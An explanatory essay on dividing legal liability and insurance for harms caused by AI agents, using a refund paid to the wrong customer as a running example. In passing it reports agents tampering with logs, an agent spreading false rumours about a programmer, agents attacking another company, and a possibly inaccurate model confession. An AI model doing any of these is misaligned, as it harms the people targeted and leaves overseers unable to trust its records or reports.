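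Keith reports that speakers at the October event expected insurers to struggle to set prices, partly because the technology changes quickly and partly because different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of a $200,000 claim, and charges each shop $3,000 a year. It collects $3 million and expects to pay $2 million. If the accidents are independent, claims will exceed premiums in about one year in 20. But if all the shops use the same model and one flaw affects them all at once, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $200 million in a bad one. The average cost is still $2 million a year, but one bad year would use up almost 67 years of premiums.

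Insurance also wouldn't remove the threat of prosecution or prison. California law bars insurers from covering a policyholder's wilful wrongdoing. A shop convicted under Hawley and Murphy's bill might still be covered for the courier's $200,000 if a court decided that its recklessness wasn't wilful, but the insurer would have a strong reason to argue that it was.

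## Proposals for dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users

A liability insurer pays what its policyholder owes, so somebody first has to decide who owes what. This question has become more pressing in the United States because the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflicts over who pays. Academics and campaigners who have proposed answers mostly agree that a company shouldn't escape liability by blaming its software, but they disagree about which company should pay and how much.

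### A refund to the wrong Chen

Suppose the shop's manager tells the refund agent, "Refund Chen for the broken kettle." Two customers called Chen have bought the $38 kettle. The agent searches by surname, finds both orders and refunds the newer one. That order belongs to Li Chen, whose kettle works and who doesn't answer the shop's emails. The shop still owes Amy Chen $38 for the broken kettle, so it has lost $38 and wants someone else to share the cost.

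Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that a machine learning system always starts from a goal a person chose, and that people make further choices at every later stage. He sorts these choices into five layers. The right-hand column applies the layers to the Chen refund.

| Layer | Who makes the choice | What might have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Model developer and its investors | The developer rewarded finished tasks more than correct ones |
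| 1. Training | Model developer | Training left the model inclined to guess when a request was unclear |
| 2. Deployment | Agent vendor and shop | The harness allowed a payment after a search that found two customers |
| 3. Use | Manager | She didn't give an order number |
| 4. Continuing care | Shop | Nobody reviewed the refunds or acted on earlier complaints |

At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the choice belongs to a particular party, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the responsibility that party should bear. The share grows with how specifically the party intended the result. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The manufacturer doesn't choose any particular roll, but it does choose the die. If five identical rolls in a row would cause damage, a clear warning might shift responsibility to the person who keeps rolling.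 (Hilbert puts the chance of this at 0.01%, which is right for one particular number. For any number, it is about 0.08%.)

The manager came closest to intending the refund, since she wanted to pay someone named Chen. But she may not have known there were two customers with that name, while the search result in the harness listed both. The developer had no intentions about refunds, though it may have known that its model tends to guess. Responsibility therefore depends mostly on what each party knew or should have known, as it already does in negligence law. The objective adds very little, because it was the same on the days when the agent picked the right customer. Hilbert's layers seem most useful as a checklist, so that a court doesn't look only at the last person who typed an instruction.

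These proposals don't determine the size of each party's share. A judge could reasonably assign the shop 70% or 30% of the blame for the Chen refund, and Hilbert concedes that dividing responsibility among many companies is a gap in present law. One of his models is the American law on polluted land, under which a responsible company can owe the whole clean-up cost unless it shows a reasonable way to divide it. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court accepted a 9% share for two railways. The trial judge had multiplied their fraction of the land, their fraction of the years and the fraction of the pollution that came from the relevant chemicals, then added a margin for error. The effect of a vague instruction can't be measured this way.

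The rule for dividing liability matters most when somebody can't pay. Suppose that, on the courier's $200,000 claim, a court finds the shop 50% at fault, the vendor 40% and the model developer 10%, and that the shop and the vendor are bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, the courier collects $20,000. Under joint and several liability, it can collect the full $200,000 from the developer, which can't recover anything from the other two. Hilbert generally favours proportional shares but accepts joint and several liability where nobody can separate the contributions, as could be true of most cases involving agents.

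Hilbert also overstates some of the court decisions he relies on. He writes that a company using AI to screen job applicants "was held liable", citing *Mobley v. Workday*, but the judge in that case had only let the claim continue. He discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center start from animal law. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether someone accountable controls them. Weinstock gives these examples in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026):

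| | Accountable owner | No accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

The shop owns the refund agent. Weinstock thinks access to money makes an agent much more dangerous, but this one can pay only $100 at a time, so the scheme would probably still class it as a Pomeranian. Without the cap, it would be closer to a pit bull, which the scheme regulates more strictly. An attractive feature of the scheme is that a deployer could move its agent into a less strictly regulated class by reducing what the agent can do.

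For Amy Chen, the Harvard scheme and Hilbert's layers both mean that the shop can't blame the agent and has to supervise it. But the animal comparison is less useful for the shop's claim against its suppliers, because a dog normally has one owner and people rarely sue the company that trained it. Dog law also varies on whether an owner must have been careless to be liable. California makes owners pay for most bites even if the dog had never bitten anyone, while in some other states liability depends on whether the owner knew or should have known that the dog was dangerous.

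People harmed by an AI system may not be compensated even when it has an identifiable owner. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* classes New York's MyCity chatbot as a "Pomeranian", a system whose owner remains responsible for compensating anyone it harms. Yet the city could probably have avoided paying by relying on the rule that an official's mistake doesn't bind the government.

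Wolves, the agents with no owner, are the most original part of the proposal, but they are also the hardest to find examples of. Harvard Magazine describes OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but those agents had an owner, which identified itself within about ten days. The agent that spread rumours presumably had one too, since somebody had to supply the computer and the model it ran on. A victim who can't find an agent's owner may be no better off than the victim of an agent without one, but the remedies differ, because better records can help find a hidden owner.

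Weinstock argues that agents may one day report to one another through thousands of layers, so that nobody can connect the harm to a person. He also worries about agents that somebody started and then forgot, which he compares to stray dogs. Hilbert maintains that the chain of human choices gets weaker but never breaks, unless a system could replace all its goals with ones that did not derive in any way from a person. Both could be right, because a person could be responsible for harm even if the victim could not prove it.

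Weinstock suggests something like incorporation for agents that nobody can trace, which would let a victim sue the agent itself. Shruti Rajagopalan objects to such proposals in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but that it has always worked through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. A victim who sued an incorporated agent with no officers and no money could collect nothing. Weinstock also proposes insurance pools and compensation funds, which could supply the money, but a fund could pay victims even if the agent were not incorporated.

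### Negligence or strict liability

The usual economic argument is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Under a test named after the American judge Learned Hand, a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented.

Suppose the vendor supplies 1,000 shops, and each loses $38 a year to a mix-up like the Chen refund, for a total of $38,000. If a check for duplicate names would cost the vendor $5,000 a year and prevent nine-tenths of the losses, the vendor would be negligent not to add it. A shop that built its own check for $500 a year would save about $34, so leaving it out isn't negligent. The manager also has an excuse for not looking up order numbers. If she gives the agent 1,000 instructions a year and each lookup takes ten seconds, she would spend nearly three hours on them, which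 at $20 an hour is worth more than the $38 saved. If the agent could pay out $4,000 at a time, both the shop and the manager would have to be more careful.

Once the vendor has added the check, mix-ups still cost $3,800 a year. The shops bear that loss under negligence, while under strict liability the vendor pays it and could recover it by charging each shop $3.80 more. Either rule gives the vendor good reason to add the check. Strict liability also gives it a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to ask about, and shops don't have to prove what the vendor did wrong. But a shop that always gets its money back has less reason to write clear instructions, so strict liability usually needs an exception for careless users.

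Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, would combine strict liability with negligence. He thinks developers can generally prevent harm at the lowest cost because they choose the training data, design and safeguards, and that they can spread the cost through their prices. He would treat bad training data like a manufacturing defect, making developers strictly liable when it leads to poor performance. American courts usually treat a harmful AI output as a design problem instead. Herbosch would apply negligence to users who know an agent's risks and use it recklessly.

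Under Herbosch's proposal, a victim would still need to show that the training data was poor, and a mistake alone wouldn't prove this because even well-trained models make mistakes. Herbosch suggests borrowing from medical malpractice, where courts sometimes award compensation for a lost chance. Suppose careless training raised an agent's rate of wrong refunds from 1% to 2%. Half of the errors would have happened anyway, and nobody can tell which half. If a court required each claimant to show that carelessness was more likely than not the cause, no one would receive anything. Under the lost-chance approach, each claimant would receive half of the loss, or $19 for a $38 refund. Establishing the two error rates would still require access to the developer's tests.

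Herbosch proposes that users' responsibility should grow with their ability to make an informed choice. A doctor who treats a patient based only on a chatbot's analysis, despite knowing that it makes mistakes, should bear more of the blame than someone riding in a self-driving car. For the shop, it would matter whether the vendor had explained that the agent picks the newest match when two customers share a name. If it had, the manager's vague instruction looks careless, though if the explanation was on page 40 of the documentation, she was warned but could hardly make an informed choice. This rule would give vendors a reason to write more warnings, so courts would need to ask what users in her position actually understand.

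*Acting with AI* (2026) approaches the same issue by distinguishing between using an agent as a tool, planning with it, and cases where the agent deviates on its own. The manager would have shared in the plan if the agent had proposed paying Li Chen and she had agreed, but she never saw the name.

The strongest argument against strict liability is that it could keep useful agents off the market. A charge of $3.80 won't do that, but the risk is greater where an agent's benefits go mostly to other people. Herbosch observes that early versions of a technology can help make later ones safer, but today's buyers won't pay for that benefit. A developer that pays for every early accident may therefore give up too soon, so he thinks society should bear part of the risk in some cases. This doesn't explain why the person injured by an early version should bear it, and a public fund would be fairer.

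The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states from a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, on the grounds that no victim or deployer could absorb or insure it. It would exempt deployers and users and void contracts that made them indemnify the developer, according to the institute's summary (2026). A developer that published its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving modified copies. The institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would instead authorise joint and several liability across all the companies that contribute to a product.

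### Insurance on the nuclear model

A catastrophe could cost more than the developer is worth, and strict liability doesn't help victims if the developer is bankrupt. American nuclear law addresses the same problem with compulsory insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of each nuclear reactor has to buy as much private insurance as is available. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a second layer, up to a fixed amount for each reactor. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the industry's liability stops at the maximum insurance available to it. Congress would have to decide what to do about any remaining losses.

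*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying this model to developers of the most advanced AI. They would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses, and they would have to carry insurance. Their liability would also be exclusive, so victims couldn't sue deployers or users. This is nearly the opposite of Hilbert's layers. Trout gives up on dividing responsibility fairly among the parties so that victims know whom to sue and can expect to be paid.

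Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers each buy $50 million of insurance and each promise up to $1 billion to a common pool. If one of them causes a $3 billion accident, its insurer pays $50 million and each developer pays $590 million. If the accident costs $10 billion, the scheme pays $5.05 billion and the victims or taxpayers bear the rest. In the United States, the operators of more than 90 reactors would share the cost of a nuclear accident, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, and the one that caused the accident might be bankrupt.

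The $50 million is realistic, since it is the most that Munich Re, a large German insurer, offers to cover errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of another AI insurer said that cover worth billions "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A law that required developers to buy insurance would therefore have to start with a small amount of private cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for losses that private insurers can't absorb, but introduce it in stages.

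In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) prefers a mutual insurer owned jointly by the leading AI companies. It would enforce standards and review its members' incidents. Companies that have to help pay for their competitors' accidents have a reason to check on them. Nuclear operators set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But members of a mutual also share an interest in low premiums and lenient standards. A LawAI post, whose author works for an AI insurer, leaves open whether insurers will reduce harm or just help policyholders avoid paying for it.

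None of these schemes would apply to the Chen refund. Compulsory car insurance would be a closer model for the courier's $200,000 claim. A state could require businesses to carry modest insurance before giving an agent access to other companies' systems, so that the courier could still recover something if the shop went bankrupt.

### Agents from several suppliers

So far one agent has made the Chen refund. Suppose instead that the shop uses one company's coordinating agent, which chooses other agents to help it. The coordinator asks a second company's agent to find the order. That agent finds both Chens' orders, picks the newer one and adds a note about the other. It passes its results to a third company's agent, which drops the note when shortening them. The coordinator sees only Li Chen's order and refunds her.

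Each supplier can blame another. The search agent reported both customers, the summary was shorter, as requested, and the coordinator paid the only customer passed to it. AIhub uses the term "distributed causation" for cases like this, in which nobody controls every step.

Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, explains why existing rules fit this case badly. The law on defective components normally concerns parts that a manufacturer chose in advance, but here the coordinator chose them while it was running. Its developer may never have heard of the third company, and the shop may not know that its customers' orders went there. A court could treat all three suppliers as joint wrongdoers, but it needs to know what passed between their agents to divide the loss.

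She also argues that California's AB 316 doesn't specify which of several companies loses the defense that the AI acted on its own. This seems a smaller problem, because all of them would probably lose it, though they could still blame one another.

Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose between joint and several liability, proportional shares, and a presumption that the coordinator's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. The presumption would work well when that developer decides which outside agents its product may call, since it could insist on contracts and records. It would be harsh on the developer if the shop itself had added the third company's agent.

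### What a usable record contains

Srinivasan would require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner, permissions and authority. A usable record needs both. This is what one might look like for the Chen refund, with A, B and C standing for the coordinating, search and summary agents:

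```
On behalf of: the shop (instruction from the manager's account)
Instruction:  "Refund Chen for the broken kettle"
Authority:    read orders; refund one item, up to $100; ends 11:00
Agents:       A (Company X), B (Company Y), C (Company Z),
              with the model and software version of each

10:02  A delegates to B: "Find Chen's kettle order." May read orders.
10:02  B calls search_orders(name="Chen", item="kettle")
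       Result: 5102, Amy Chen; 5377, Li Chen
10:03  B delegates to C: "Shorten this for A: order 5377, Li Chen.
       Another match: 5102, Amy Chen." No tools.
10:03  C returns to A: "Order 5377, Li Chen."
10:04  A calls issue_refund(order=5377, amount=38)
       Result: refund completed
```

The first lines identify who answers for the task and what they allowed. The arguments and results show where the second customer disappeared. Without the delegation to C, the shop would probably blame B.

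Each company's harness should write its part of the record, because a model's own account can be wrong, as the PocketOS confession may have been. The records should be stored where agents can't alter them, since some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs. All three companies need to use the same task number and format. OpenTelemetry, a software project, has already published conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls, and the American standards agency NIST is working on how agents should identify themselves. Srinivasan complains that no law requires companies to use any of this.

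Websites could also check tags before letting an agent in. Weinstock imagines a bank that turns away agents without one, or a shop that lets them browse but not buy. This would help with honest owners, but a thief could copy a tag or register one under a false name. An agent that works through its user's browser might not show one. Perplexity declined to let Amazon recognise its agent this way.

Even a complete record can show only that the manager's account sent the instruction, not that she was at the keyboard or which Chen she meant. It shows that C left out Amy Chen, but not why the model did so or whether better training would have prevented it. Actions that an agent took through an unrecorded tool won't appear. Because the record contains the names and purchases of two customers, the shop can't keep it forever or send it to every supplier that asks. The three companies can also accept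 the whole record and still disagree about how much of the $38 each of them owes.
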